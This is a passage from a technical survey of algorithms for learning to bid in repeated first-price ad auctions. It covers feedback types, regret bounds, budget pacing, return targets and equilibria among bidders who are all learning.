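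If v and m were unrelated, she could still combine the two kinds of data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues rule this out with a market in which all bids between 1/4 and 3/4 earn 1/8 on average, except in one narrow window. Inside the window, the better items come with slightly lower competing bids and the worse items with slightly higher ones, so a bid in the middle of the window wins more of the better items and earns a little extra. But the overall distributions of v and of m are each the same as they would be without the window, so she can't learn that it exists by bidding on either side of it.

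She has to test each possible window separately. With about T^(1/3) windows, she loses about T^(2/3) during the search, by the same calculation as for win/loss feedback with known values.

### Learning from the auctions she wins

Feng and colleagues designed WIN-EXP for a bidder with unknown values and transparent feedback. The algorithm picks bids at random from a weighted grid. When the bidder loses, she doesn't know what bids above m, the highest competing bid, would have earned, so she has to correct for those missing results.

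Suppose she bids 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, m is 0.3 and the item is worth 0.9. Two of the three bids win. If she wins, she can work out that a bid of 0.4 earns 0.5, and she divides this by her 2/3 chance of winning to get 0.75. If she loses, she records zero. The average of these entries is 0.5, the true payoff. (WIN-EXP also subtracts 1 from every payoff first, which the regret proof needs.)

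With K bids on the grid, her regret against the best of them over T auctions is at most 4√(T log K). For a million auctions, this bound is about 10,500 with a thousand bids and about 14,900 with a million. With a million bids, the √(KT) rate of an ordinary bandit method would be as large as the number of auctions.

Feng and colleagues prove this for a more general problem, which they call learning with outcome-based feedback. Each round ends in one of several outcomes. The learner sees what every bid would have earned under the outcome that occurred, and how likely each bid was to produce each outcome. With N outcomes, regret is at most 2√(2NT log K). A single-item auction has two outcomes, winning and losing. In search advertising, the outcomes are a click and no click. Search engines' bid simulators estimate the chance of a click and the cost per click at each bid. In simulations, WIN-EXP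 beat an ordinary bandit method even when those estimates contained errors.

WIN-EXP works for any sequence of values and competing bids, but it needs a minimum gap between different competing bids. If no grid point lies between two of them, the grid may miss the best bid altogether. Feng and colleagues therefore make the grid spacing smaller than both 1/T and the smallest gap, Δ. The bound against every bid from 0 to 1 is then 4√(T log max(T, 1/Δ)) + 1. For a million independent draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest gap is typically around one in a trillion, so the logarithm is only about twice log T. An adversary can make the gap so small that the bound exceeds T.

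### Taking the grid from past competing bids

When the pairs are independent draws, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoid the condition on gaps by using observed competing bids as the grid. Suppose the good items always come with a competing bid of 0.437 and the worthless ones with 0.438. On a grid of hundredths, a bid of 0.43 never wins and a bid of 0.44 wins everything. But once the bidder has seen 0.437, she can add it to her grid.

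In any set of past auctions, lowering a bid to the nearest competing bid below it wins the same items for less money. The best bid in hindsight is therefore zero or one of the observed competing bids. If the bidder chooses only from this list in later auctions, she can do worse only when a new competing bid falls strictly between two neighbouring entries, which becomes rare as the list grows.

With transparent feedback she sees the competing bid after every auction, win or lose, and these bids make up her list. She restarts after 1, 3, 7, 15 auctions and so on, each time with all the competing bids seen so far. Between restarts she runs Exp3.FPA, a close relative of WIN-EXP that occasionally makes the highest bid on the list so that she keeps winning and seeing values. The proved bound for a million auctions is about 250,000.

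With winning-bid feedback, she has to lose on purpose to build the list. In a series of a million auctions, she bids zero in the first 10,000 and records m each time. She sorts these observations and keeps roughly every hundredth one, which leaves about 100 candidate bids. She then runs an ordinary bandit method on them for the rest of the series. Leaving out constants, she loses 10,000 from bidding zero, √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000 from the bandit method, and another 10,000 from the gaps between candidates, which affect up to one auction in a hundred. Each of these losses is T^(2/3). The proved bound has much larger constants, and it is smaller than the number of auctions only when there are more than about 20 million.

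Against an adversary, past competing bids may say nothing about future ones, so the bidder needs smoothness instead. In a smooth market, a small change in her bid changes her average payoff by at most 2/σ times as much, and an evenly spaced grid is good enough. She needs about √T bids with transparent feedback and T^(1/3) with win/loss feedback. (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues print T^(2/3) for the second grid, but their proof works only with T^(1/3).)

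### A range of good bids too narrow to find

Under win/loss feedback, the bidder never sees m, so they can't build a list from it. Suppose half the items are worth 1 and face a competing bid of 0.4. The other half are worth nothing and face a competing bid of 0.4 + ε, where ε is tiny.

| Bid | What she wins | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Nothing | 0 |
| From 0.4 to just under 0.4 + ε | Only the good items | About 0.30 |
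| 0.4 + ε or more | Everything | At most 0.10 |

If she doesn't know where the good range is, bids outside it show her only that low bids lose and high bids win a mixture of good and worthless items. She can close in on the range by repeatedly bidding halfway between her highest losing bid and her lowest winning bid. If ε were 0.0001, this would take about a dozen auctions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues make the range narrower than 9^(−T) and choose its position at random, so that T auctions are not enough to find it. They prove that any algorithm then has regret of at least T/13.

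No real exchange accepts bids that fine. If an exchange allows only K different bids, an ordinary bandit method has regret of order √(KT) over T auctions in any market. Ignoring constants, regret over a million auctions is 10,000 with 100 allowed bids and 100,000 with 10,000 allowed bids. So an advertiser with win/loss feedback can still learn to bid despite the impossibility result, but a finer price scale can make this much harder.

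UCBID avoids this trap in second-price auctions partly because its guarantee assumes that v and m are independent. The payment rule also helps, since the best bid is then the average value. Even in the market above, a second-price bidder who won one item of each kind would learn both competing bids from her bills and know to bid 0.4, whereas first-price bills would show only her own bids.

Learning is also possible in first-price auctions when the item's value is independent of the competing bids. A bid slightly above the best one then wins at least as often, for items of the same average value, at a slightly higher price. Choosing from a grid of about T^(1/3) bids therefore loses little, and an ordinary bandit method achieves regret of order T^(2/3). No method can do better in general, because the same limit applies even to a bidder who knows her value. In second-price auctions, UCBID achieves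 regret of order √T.

An adversary who isn't limited to smooth markets can defeat the bidder even under full feedback. In a construction by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the adversary starts with the interval of bids from 1/2 to 2/3 and, before each auction, cuts it to its top or bottom third at random. The item is then equally likely to be worth 1, with m at the bottom of the new interval, or worth 0, with m at the top. Some fixed bid lies inside all the intervals, so it wins every item worth 1 and none worth 0, and earns at least 1/6 per auction on average. The bidder can't predict the next cut and averages at most 1/8, so her regret is at least T/24. WIN-EXP's bound fails here because the gaps between competing bids shrink by a factor of three each time. A bidder who knew each value beforehand would stay out of the auctions for worthless items.

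### Faster rates when value and competition are unrelated

Achddou and colleagues get much lower regret by making stronger assumptions. In their model, each value is drawn independently from one distribution, each competing bid m is drawn independently from another distribution F, and the value is independent of m. The bidder uses UCBid1 if she knows F. If she doesn't, she uses UCBid1+, which requires seeing m after every auction.

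Regret generally grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on √T in the worst case, even if the bidder knows F from the start. In the earlier two-point example, a bidder whose value is very close to 0.8 needs a great many purchases to learn which of the two bids is better.

Regret grows more slowly if F is strictly log-concave and its density is well behaved near the best bid. It is then of order log² T if F is known, and grows no faster than T^(1/3+ε) for any ε > 0 if F is unknown.

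In these markets the payoff curve is rounded at the top, so a bid that misses the best one by d loses only about d². After t auctions, the error in the estimate of v is about 1/√t. This shifts the bid by a similar amount and loses about 1/t, and these losses add up very slowly. Errors in F matter more. To compare two bids that are d apart, the bidder mainly needs the share of competing bids that fall between them, and her error in that share is about √(d/t). She may confuse the two bids when d² is smaller than this error, which happens when d is below about t^(−1/3). She therefore loses about t^(−2/3) in auction t, and about T^(1/3) in total over T auctions. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 1,000.

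Achddou and colleagues also tested the method on 56,607 competing bids from one advertiser's campaign. UCBid1+ had much lower regret than WIN-EXP and an ordinary bandit method.

These gains depend on independence, and UCBid1+ can fail badly without it. Suppose half the items are worth 1 and face a competing bid of 0.3, and the other half are worth nothing and face 0.5. The best bid is 0.3, which earns 0.35 on average. But a bidder who bids 0.3 wins only the items worth 1, so her estimate of v rises. Once it passes 0.7, UCBid1+ bids 0.5. She then wins the worthless items as well, and her estimate falls until she goes back to 0.3. In the long run she bids 0.5 in about 43% of auctions and earns nothing from them on average. Over a million auctions, she earns about 150,000 less than if she had always bid 0.3. WIN-EXP would settle on 0.3 if its grid contained that bid.

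A bidder who sees the competing bid m after each win can test for this by grouping the items she won by m and comparing the average value in each group. If the averages differ clearly, she should use WIN-EXP or Exp3.FPA.

### When the sale might have happened anyway

An advertiser may make a sale even if she loses the auction. Suppose shoppers who see her ad spend 0.5 on average, and similar shoppers who don't see it spend 0.4. The impression is worth 0.1 to her, and a program that treats it as worth 0.5 will bid far too much. Wen, Han and Zhou (2025) study this version of the problem in *Joint Value Estimation and Bidding in Repeated First-Price Auctions*. The bidder has to lose some auctions as well as win some to learn her value.

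They assume that the average difference an ad makes is a linear function of d known features, such as the website and the time of day. Given those features, the difference must be independent of m. If the bidder always sees m and the competing bids are independent draws, regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. With win/loss feedback, it is d^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The benchmark is the best bid for each impression given its features, a higher standard than one fixed bid.

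### What to ask the exchange for

The most useful information a bidder can request is m after each individual auction, including the ones she wins, so that she can match it to the value she later observes. A daily summary of competing bids is enough for UCBid1+, but she can't use it to check whether v and m are related. If the exchange refuses to give her m, she should at least ask for the winning bid when she loses, since she can use it to build a list of candidate bids.

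Google's minimum-bid report meets this request. Google's help page for buyers, *Bid data sharing*, says the report covers both wins and losses, and that nobody can opt out of it in first-price auctions. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* describes the industry as moving towards this kind of disclosure, partly because of Google's example.

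The reports also have to be truthful. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* considers a seller who reports the larger of m and an independent fake bid. A bidder who believes these reports overestimates the competition, and the best bid she calculates can rise but never fall. Suppose her value is 0.6 and both m and the fake bid are uniform between 0 and 1. Her best bid is really 0.3, but the reports lead her to bid 0.4. Her average profit falls from 0.09 to 0.08, and her average payment rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Outsiders can't easily check whether a seller is doing this. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a US court declined to make Google publish the auction code of its ad server for publishers.

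An exchange may have legitimate reasons to disclose less. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that the winning bid is the exchange's revenue from that auction, which it may want to keep private. Bidders want to see their rivals' bids but not to reveal their own.

Publishers may also fear lower prices. In *Facing The Cruel Reality Of First-Price Auctions*, a column written from the sellers' side, Wang argues, without price data, that minimum-bid reports let buyers shade down towards the second-highest bid, which is already shaded, so prices keep falling. Prices should fall from the level they reached when many buyers still bid their values, but under the conditions of revenue equivalence they would settle at the average second-price level, not below it.

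Bergemann and Hörner (2018), in *Should First-Price Auctions Be Transparent?*, give sellers a stronger reason to be cautious about revealing bids. In their model, each bidder's value stays the same from one auction to the next. If the seller publishes all bids or just the winning ones, there is an equilibrium in which bidders with different values make the same bid. The seller then earns little, and the item may not go to the bidder who values it most. If bidders learn only whether they won, no such equilibrium exists and the allocation is efficient. The model doesn't show that bidders would settle on the equilibrium with identical bids, and an advertiser's values usually change from one impression to the next. But where the same few firms compete repeatedly for similar items, a seller has some reason to prefer win/loss feedback, even though it is the hardest for a bidder to learn from.

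## Bidding with a budget or a required return

A bidder with a budget can't simply bid her value, even in a second-price auction. If she does, she may spend the day's budget by mid-morning and miss better or cheaper items in the afternoon. The standard second-price remedy is to multiply every value by the same factor and bid the result. This is simple only because she still bids truthfully, treating the scaled value as her value, so the remedy has to be modified for first-price auctions.

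### The shadow price of money

Suppose the bidder can spend at most ρT over T auctions, or ρ per auction on average. Each dollar she spends now also costs her the profit she could have made with it later. This lost profit per dollar, L, is the shadow price of money. Winning at a price of m then gains her v − (1 + L)m, which is positive when m is below v/(1 + L). In a second-price auction, bidding v/(1 + L) wins her exactly the auctions where this gain is positive, without her having to know m. The factor 1/(1 + L) is her pacing multiplier.

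The argument still depends on truthful bidding, even though this bid is below v. *The Best of Many Worlds* (2020) makes this explicit in its derivation. The bidder is in the same position as someone with no budget limit and a value of v/(1 + L), and she bids that adjusted value truthfully.

Suppose her value is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, m is uniform between 0 and 1, and her budget is 0.05 per auction. If she bids her value, she spends an average of 0.2 per auction, so her money runs out a quarter of the way through the series and her profit over the whole series averages 0.05 per auction. With L = 1, she bids half her value, spends an average of 0.05 per auction and makes an average profit of 0.15.

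She doesn't know the right L at the start, but she can find it by watching her spending. Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, call this adaptive pacing. After each auction she changes L to

L + η × (payment − ρ),

or to zero if the result is negative. Here η is a small step, of order 1/√T. With η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, paying 0.4 for an item raises L by 0.00035, and losing an auction lowers it by 0.00005. The rule uses only her own payments, so it works even if the exchange tells her nothing about m after a loss.

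If the pairs of values and competing bids (v, m) are independent draws from one distribution, regret is of order √T. Balseiro and Gur's proof also required v and m to be unrelated and assumed the problem had a particular smooth shape. *The Best of Many Worlds* removes both conditions. Removing the first matters because v and m usually rise together in practice.

A budget makes changes in the market much more harmful. *The Best of Many Worlds* shows that regret can be of order T even if the distribution changes only once. Suppose a bidder has 250,000 to spend over a million auctions, and m is always 0.5, so she can afford half the items. Each item in the first half of the auctions is worth 0.8 to her. The items in the second half are either all worth 1 or all worth nothing, and she can't tell which beforehand. If she saves her money and they are worth nothing, she earns 150,000 less than she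 could have. If she spends it in the first half and they are worth 1, she earns 100,000 less. The best compromise is to spend 60% of the money in the first half, which still leaves a regret of 60,000 in either case. Regular cycles do less damage, because she can learn to spread her money over them. With cycles of q auctions, regret is of order √(qT) for a suitable step size.

Balseiro and Gur show that when competing bids are arbitrary, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction ρ/v̄ of the best profit in hindsight, where v̄ is the highest possible value. With ρ = 0.05 and v̄ = 1, that fraction is 5%.

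### The same program at first price

At first price, the bidder's profit less the shadow cost of her spending is

(v − (1 + L)b) × F(b)

on average. The expression equals (1 + L) × (v/(1 + L) − b) × F(b), so its best bid is the one that an unconstrained bidder would make if her value were v/(1 + L). Scaling the value is still right. But the scaled value is no longer the bid, and she needs F to get from one to the other.

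Suppose a firm leaves its second-price program running after the exchange switches to first price. The program bids v/(1 + L) and adjusts L until spending matches the budget, or until L reaches zero. With the same values as before and m again uniform between 0 and 1, it would settle at these averages:

| Budget per auction | Multiplier it settles on | Profit per auction | Best possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
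| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| 0.40 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |

A tight budget hides the old program's mistake because it forces the bids down. With a larger budget, the program raises its bids when money is left unspent, and at a budget of 0.40 it bids the full value and earns nothing. A firm that tested the program only on advertisers with tight budgets would miss the mistake.

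The program does well in the top two rows partly by luck, because when m is uniform from zero, the best bid happens to be a fixed share of the value. That isn't true in the earlier two-point example, where m is 0.2 or 0.5 and the value is 0.7 or 0.9, each with equal chance. If the budget is too large to matter, the best rule there bids 0.2 at the lower value and 0.5 at the higher one, and earns 0.325 per auction. The best single multiplier, 2/7, gives bids of 0.2 and 0.257 and earns about 0.286, which is less than the 0.300 from bidding 0.2 every time. So even a learning algorithm that finds the best multiplier earns about 39,000 less than the best rule over a million auctions.

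### Learning F and the shadow price together

Balseiro and Gur left open how to extend adaptive pacing to first-price auctions. Ai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) were the first to take up the problem, in *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints*. They begin with an example meant to show how much it differs from the second-price problem. The value v is uniform between 0.4 and 1, m is uniform between 0 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.5 per auction. A bidder who foresaw every competing bid would earn an average of 0.45 per auction. Without that foresight, her best strategy is to bid v/2, which earns an average of 0.26.

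The gap comes entirely from using the second-price benchmark, which only a bidder who knew m in advance could earn in a first-price auction. The budget isn't a cause, since neither bidder spends much more than half of it. Ai and colleagues sensibly replace that benchmark with the best strategy for a bidder who knows the distributions of v and m but not the individual draws.

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the series, estimating how much later profit each possible amount of remaining money will bring in. A winning bid of b then has two costs, the payment and the future profit lost by having b less to spend. When values and competing bids are independent draws, regret is of order √T under full feedback and T^(7/12) under winning-bid feedback, up to logarithmic factors. The method for winning-bid feedback borrows from survival analysis, which handles data on patients who leave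 a study before it ends. Their survival times are known only to exceed the time they stayed, and a win at 0.3 similarly shows only that m was no higher than 0.3.

The main weakness is that the algorithm discounts profit by a factor λ below 1 for every auction the bidder has to wait. At λ = 0.9, a dollar earned a hundred auctions from now counts for about 0.003 cents, which makes little sense for an advertiser with a million auctions a day. Even with λ = 0.9, the proved regret bound for a million auctions is over four million, and it rises steeply as λ approaches 1. Ai and colleagues also remark that in this limit the best bid has the form v/(1 + x), where x doesn't depend on v. The two-point example contradicts this, because with plenty of money x would have to be 2.5 at a value of 0.7 and 0.8 at a value of 0.9.

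The method in *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) needs no discounting and is much closer to adaptive pacing. The bidder estimates F from past competing bids and picks the bid that maximises (v − (1 + L)b) × F(b). She then adjusts L as before, but uses her estimated average payment, b × F(b), instead of the actual payment. She stops when her remaining budget is less than the highest possible value. With full feedback and independent draws, her regret is of order √(T log T) against the best strategy that knows both distributions and never exceeds the budget. Even without a budget, no bidder can guarantee regret of lower order than √T, so the budget worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor. A grid of about √T bids is enough, which means a thousand bids for a million auctions.

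Winning-bid feedback causes a new difficulty because L keeps changing. A bid that she rules out when money is plentiful may be the right one when money is scarce. Wang and colleagues have her keep a list of good bids for each adjusted value v/(1 + L) instead of each original value. A change in L is then a change in value, so she can use the elimination method that Han and colleagues developed for bidders without budgets. Regret is again about √T, under a mild assumption on the distribution of her values.

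### Why the best plan may mix two bids

When a budget binds, a bidder who always makes the same bid at a given value can find it impossible to spend exactly her budget. In the two-point example, the best rule spends 0.3 per auction, but suppose the budget is only 0.2. At L = 0.125, a value of 0.9 becomes an adjusted value of 0.8, at which bids of 0.2 and 0.5 are equally good. If L is slightly higher, she always bids 0.2 and spends 0.1 per auction. If it is slightly lower, she spends 0.3. To spend exactly 0.2, she should bid 0.5 in half the auctions where her value is 0.9, and 0.2 in all the others. This earns 0.3125 on average, compared with 0.300 for always bidding 0.2.

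Wang and colleagues' method would produce roughly this mixture by letting L drift back and forth around 0.125. In *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks*, Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2023) let the bidder choose any mixture of bids from the start. They prove that some shadow price then always supports the best plan, however irregular the payoffs are. Their method runs two learning algorithms against each other. One picks bids to maximise profit less the shadow cost of spending, and the other raises the shadow price when spending runs ahead of the budget.

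Any good learning algorithm can fill either role, so the method works for first-price auctions and for many problems outside auctions. It also gives some protection against arbitrary competing bids. If no payment can exceed 1, the bidder is guaranteed about a fraction ρ of what the best fixed mixture would have earned, which is a fifth if her budget is 0.2 per auction. This guarantee is weak, but it comes from the same algorithm that has low regret when the market is stable.

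Adding a required return on spending makes this harder. She can always stop bidding to stay within a budget, but she has no such safe option with a return target, and the multiplier that enforces it can grow very large. Older methods avoided this by assuming that she could beat her target by a known margin in every auction. In advertising, that would mean her value was always above m. Castiglioni and colleagues instead require both learning algorithms to have low regret over every stretch of auctions as well as the whole series. A good stretch can then no longer make up for a long bad one later, which keeps the multipliers small.

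The method works in first-price auctions if values and bids come from finite lists. With n possible values and K possible bids, regret over T auctions grows like √(nKT), even if the bidder learns only whether it won. With 100 values and 100 bids, that is 100,000 over a million auctions, ignoring constants. The bidder never exceeds its budget, but its return may fall slightly short of the target.

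### Bidders who want value rather than profit

Many advertisers ask their software to maximise sales rather than profit, subject to a budget or to a rule such as "at least a dollar of sales for every dollar spent". Economists call such a bidder a value maximiser. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* that the overwhelming majority of advertisers who use automated bidding now maximise value subject to a required return.

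In a second-price auction, she again only has to scale her value, but now she may have to scale it up. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023) gives the bid as v(1 + λ)/λ when the only constraint is a return target of one dollar of value per dollar spent, where λ is now the multiplier on that target. Suppose her value is always 0.4 and m is uniform between 0 and 1. If she bids 0.4, she wins 40% of the auctions at an average price of 0.2, so she can pay more than 0.4 for other items and still meet her target. The best bid is 0.8, twice her value, which wins 80% of the auctions at an average price of 0.4.

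In a first-price auction, a bidder who always bids the same multiple of her value meets this target if and only if the multiple is 1 or less. With no budget, the best multiple is therefore 1. Truthful bidding is sensible again, as in a second-price auction, but here the reason is that a value maximiser doesn't mind making no profit.

However, she can usually do better than any multiplier. If m is always 0.5 and her value is 0.4 or 0.8 with equal chance, bidding truthfully wins only the items worth 0.8, for an average value of 0.4 per auction. A fixed bid of 0.5 wins every item, so she receives an average value of 0.6 and pays 0.5. Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms in non-Truthful Auctions with Budget and ROI Constraints*, give a similar example with a budget of 0.5 per auction, in which m is always 0.5 and the value is 0.5 or 1. A fixed bid of 0.5 wins every item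 and uses up the budget exactly, while the best multiplier gets two-thirds of that value.

They therefore compare the bidder with the best Lipschitz rule, whose bids never jump. With full feedback, her regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and she meets both constraints exactly. Her value and m may be related, as long as each pair is drawn independently of the others. The result also covers profit maximisers and auctions that charge any fixed mix of the first and second prices.

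Mixing bids can help a value maximiser even when her value never changes. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the value is 0.5 and m is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If she always bids 0, she wins half the auctions for free and receives an average value of 0.25, so she could spend more and still meet her return target. If she bids 1 in a third of the auctions and 0 in the rest, her average value and average payment are both 1/3. The items she wins for free offset the ones where she pays 1 for a value of 0.5.

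To find the best mixture, Deng and colleagues plot the chance of winning against the average payment for every bid, then fill in any dips with straight lines, each representing mixtures of the two bids at its ends. On the filled-in curve, one number, the return on the last dollar spent, determines what to bid at every value. The algorithm has to learn that number, and it also needs F to draw the curve, so it restarts from time to time with a better estimate of F. Its regret against the best randomised strategy is of order √T with full feedback, though it meets the return target only approximately.

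Under win/loss feedback, both groups prove a regret bound of order T^(3/4) for value maximisers. Aggarwal and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do better than T^(2/3), even when the bidder's value is constant and the only constraint is a budget. As in the earlier lower bound for win/loss feedback, one bid is slightly better than the rest, and the bidder doesn't know which. Here, though, almost any pair of bids would otherwise form an optimal mixture. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, the best possible regret is therefore between 10,000 and 31,600.

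The table sets out the main first-price guarantees, without logarithmic factors.

| Work | Constraint | Feedback | Compared with | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Budget, discounted profit | Full | Best strategy that knows the distributions | √T |
| Ai and colleagues | Budget, discounted profit | Winning-bid | Best strategy that knows the distributions | T^(7/12) |
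| Wang and colleagues | Budget | Full or winning-bid | Best strategy that knows the distributions | √T |
| Castiglioni and colleagues | Budget and return | Win/loss | Best rule on finite lists of n values and K bids | √(nKT) |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Budget and return | Full | Best Lipschitz rule | √T |
| Deng and colleagues | Return | Full | Best randomised strategy | √T |
| Deng and colleagues | Return | Win/loss | Best randomised strategy | T^(3/4) |

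An advertiser who wants profit and receives minimum-bid reports should probably start with Wang and colleagues' method, which adds one number, L, to the program she would run without a budget. The method's guarantee no longer applies if valuable items tend to come with high competing bids. In that case, she should look at Aggarwal and colleagues' method instead.

### When everyone has a budget

So far we have treated F as fixed. If the rivals have budgets too, their bids, and therefore F, depend on their own shadow prices. *Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets* (Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar, 2021) finds an equilibrium for this case. Each bidder scales down her value to allow for her budget, then makes the ordinary equilibrium bid for that scaled value, assuming her rivals have scaled theirs too.

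Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform between 0 and 1. Without budgets, each bids half their value v in a first-price auction and spends 1/6 per auction on average. If each can spend only 1/12 per auction on average, both act as if their values were v/2 and bid half of that, v/4. In a second-price auction with the same budgets, they also act as if their values were v/2, but they bid the full v/2. Each bidder spends 1/12 on average in both formats.

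This agreement follows from a theorem by Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar. The same multipliers work in every auction format where the highest bid wins, and the seller's average revenue is the same in all of them. The theorem allows bidders' values to be related through features of the item that everyone sees, such as the user's location. Goke and colleagues found that publishers' revenue returned to its old level some time after the switch to first price, and Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar offer their theorem as an explanation.

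The result assumes that bidders have to stay within their budgets only on average. This is realistic for online advertising. Google, for example, lets a campaign spend up to twice its daily budget on a given day as long as the month's total stays within the monthly limit. When budgets are strict limits in each auction, revenue equivalence fails and first-price auctions bring in more than second-price auctions. The model also assumes that bidders know the distribution of their rivals' values and budgets, so it doesn't cover how a new advertiser would learn her multiplier.

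In other work, the platform sets the multipliers. In a pacing equilibrium, every bidder bids a multiple of her value, and the multiple is 1 unless her budget binds. Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* that these multipliers are unique in first-price auctions and that an efficient algorithm can compute them. An extra dollar of budget in these auctions raises the seller's revenue by at most a dollar. Second-price auctions may have several equilibria, and a small increase in one bidder's budget can change revenue a great deal.

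Despite these advantages for the platform, the first-price pacing equilibrium can leave a bidder with no gain. If Ann values an item at 10, Bob values it at 6 and both have plenty of money, Ann pays 10 and gains nothing. She would do better to report a value just above 6. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge this incentive to misreport, and find in simulations on artificial data that it disappears as more bidders compete for each item. When few bidders compete, a bidder with money to spare still has to shade the values she reports.

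### When all the bidders adjust at once

Adaptive pacing has low regret in second-price auctions if competing bids are independent draws. But if a bidder's rivals also use it, their bids respond to hers. Balseiro and Gur prove that everyone's multipliers then converge under strong conditions, including independent values. They also show that in large markets of this kind, nobody gains much by switching to another strategy.

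Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) prove in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that no efficient method can guarantee every bidder in a second-price market low regret while respecting the bidders' budgets or return targets, unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

The proof starts by linking regret to unsteady bidding. Suppose a bidder's multiplier swings between 0.4 and 0.8. In some auctions she pays 0.7 per dollar of value, and in others she turns down items that would have cost 0.5 per dollar. With a steady multiplier, she could have got more value for the same money. Low regret for everyone therefore requires all the multipliers to stay nearly constant. But nearly constant multipliers would be an approximate pacing equilibrium, and finding one in second-price auctions is PPAD-hard. So even a platform that coordinates the bids of all its advertisers can't promise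 each of them a result close to the best in hindsight.

This result describes the worst-case market, but the problem can also appear in small markets. Yang and colleagues simulated a market of three bidders under two common kinds of pacing software, with budgets and with return targets. In every case the multipliers cycled, and each bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) shows that if every bidder uses a standard form of adaptive pacing, the market's liquid welfare is still on average at least half the best possible, whether or not the multipliers settle. Liquid welfare counts the value each bidder receives only up to what she could pay for it. The paper also bounds each bidder's regret against the multipliers that would spend exactly her budget rate in every auction. This is compatible with the impossibility result because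 those multipliers need not be the best ones in hindsight.

In *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) show that the equilibrium is unique and adaptive pacing converges to it if each bidder's spending responds more to a small percentage change in her own multiplier than to the same change in all her rivals' multipliers. This condition fails for a bidder who wins by a wide margin, because raising her own bids doesn't change her spending, while her rivals' bids set her price. It holds if enough rivals make similar bids for each type of item, but having many bidders in the market overall isn't sufficient.

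In a first-price auction, the condition holds for any bidder who spends money. If all bidders raise their multipliers by 1%, the same bidders win and everyone's spending rises by 1%. If only her rivals raise theirs, her spending can only fall, because they take items from her. Raising only her own multiplier by 1% must therefore increase her spending by 1% plus whatever her rivals' increase would have taken away. First-price payment thus makes a market of pacing bidders easier to stabilize, even though it makes pacing a poor strategy for an individual bidder.

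A rival may also try to exploit a pacing bidder instead of adapting to her. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, study two value maximisers with budgets in repeated second-price auctions. One raises or lowers her multiplier in proportion to how far her spending is from its target. The other knows this, and may gain by spending heavily for part of the series and lightly for the rest, even if she responds perfectly to each phase. For example, if his budget averages 0.1 per auction, which is too little to win him anything useful, but 0.3 is enough, he should spend 0.3 in a third of the auctions.

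Fikioris and colleagues prove that he can gain at most order T^(2/3) more by changing his bids faster than she can follow, so her simple rule holds up well. The proof assumes that each of her values is either zero or not tiny compared with his. Without that condition, he can exploit the time she takes to adjust, and his extra gain can grow almost in proportion to T. They also give an example in which a rival exploits online gradient descent, a similar way of adjusting bids. They extend the main result to first-price auctions only for a learner who always bids a multiple of her value. Large advertising platforms often bid this way in these auctions, but a bidder who is free to choose can usually earn more with another rule.

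## Bidding against rivals who are also learning

When a bidder's rivals also use learning software, their bids respond to hers, so guarantees that need independent draws from a fixed F no longer apply. Guarantees for arbitrary competing bids are more robust, but they compare her results with what a fixed bid would have earned against the bids her rivals actually made, not the bids they would have made if she had used that fixed bid all along. Even if all the bidders have low regret, we still don't know what prices they will pay.

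### What low regret leaves open

If every bidder's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint bids approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid throughout. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but there are many others, some with very low prices.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example of a first-price auction with two bidders who both value the item at 1. In a quarter of the auctions both bid 0, in a quarter both bid 0.46, in a quarter both bid 0.64, and in the rest both bid 0.73. A coin toss settles each tie. Each bidder therefore wins half the time and earns

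¼ × ½ × (1 + 0.54 + 0.36 + 0.27) = 0.271

on average. If bids are in whole cents, the best fixed bids against this pattern are the ones a cent above one of the rival's bids.

| Fixed bid | Share of auctions won | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 1/2 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 3/4 | 0.263 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 0.260 |

All of these are below 0.271, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each bidder's regret is negative, at about −6,000 over a million auctions. Yet the seller receives an average of only 0.4575 for an item worth 1 to both bidders, when ordinary competition would raise the price to about 0.99.

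Either bidder could nearly double her payoff, to 0.53, by always bidding a cent more than she had planned. Regret doesn't account for this option because it compares her payoff only with what a single fixed bid would have earned. Kolumbus and Nisan describe algorithms that would sustain such a pattern. Each algorithm follows a preset schedule of bids as long as the other does, and switches to a standard learning method if the other deviates. Both have low regret against any opponent.

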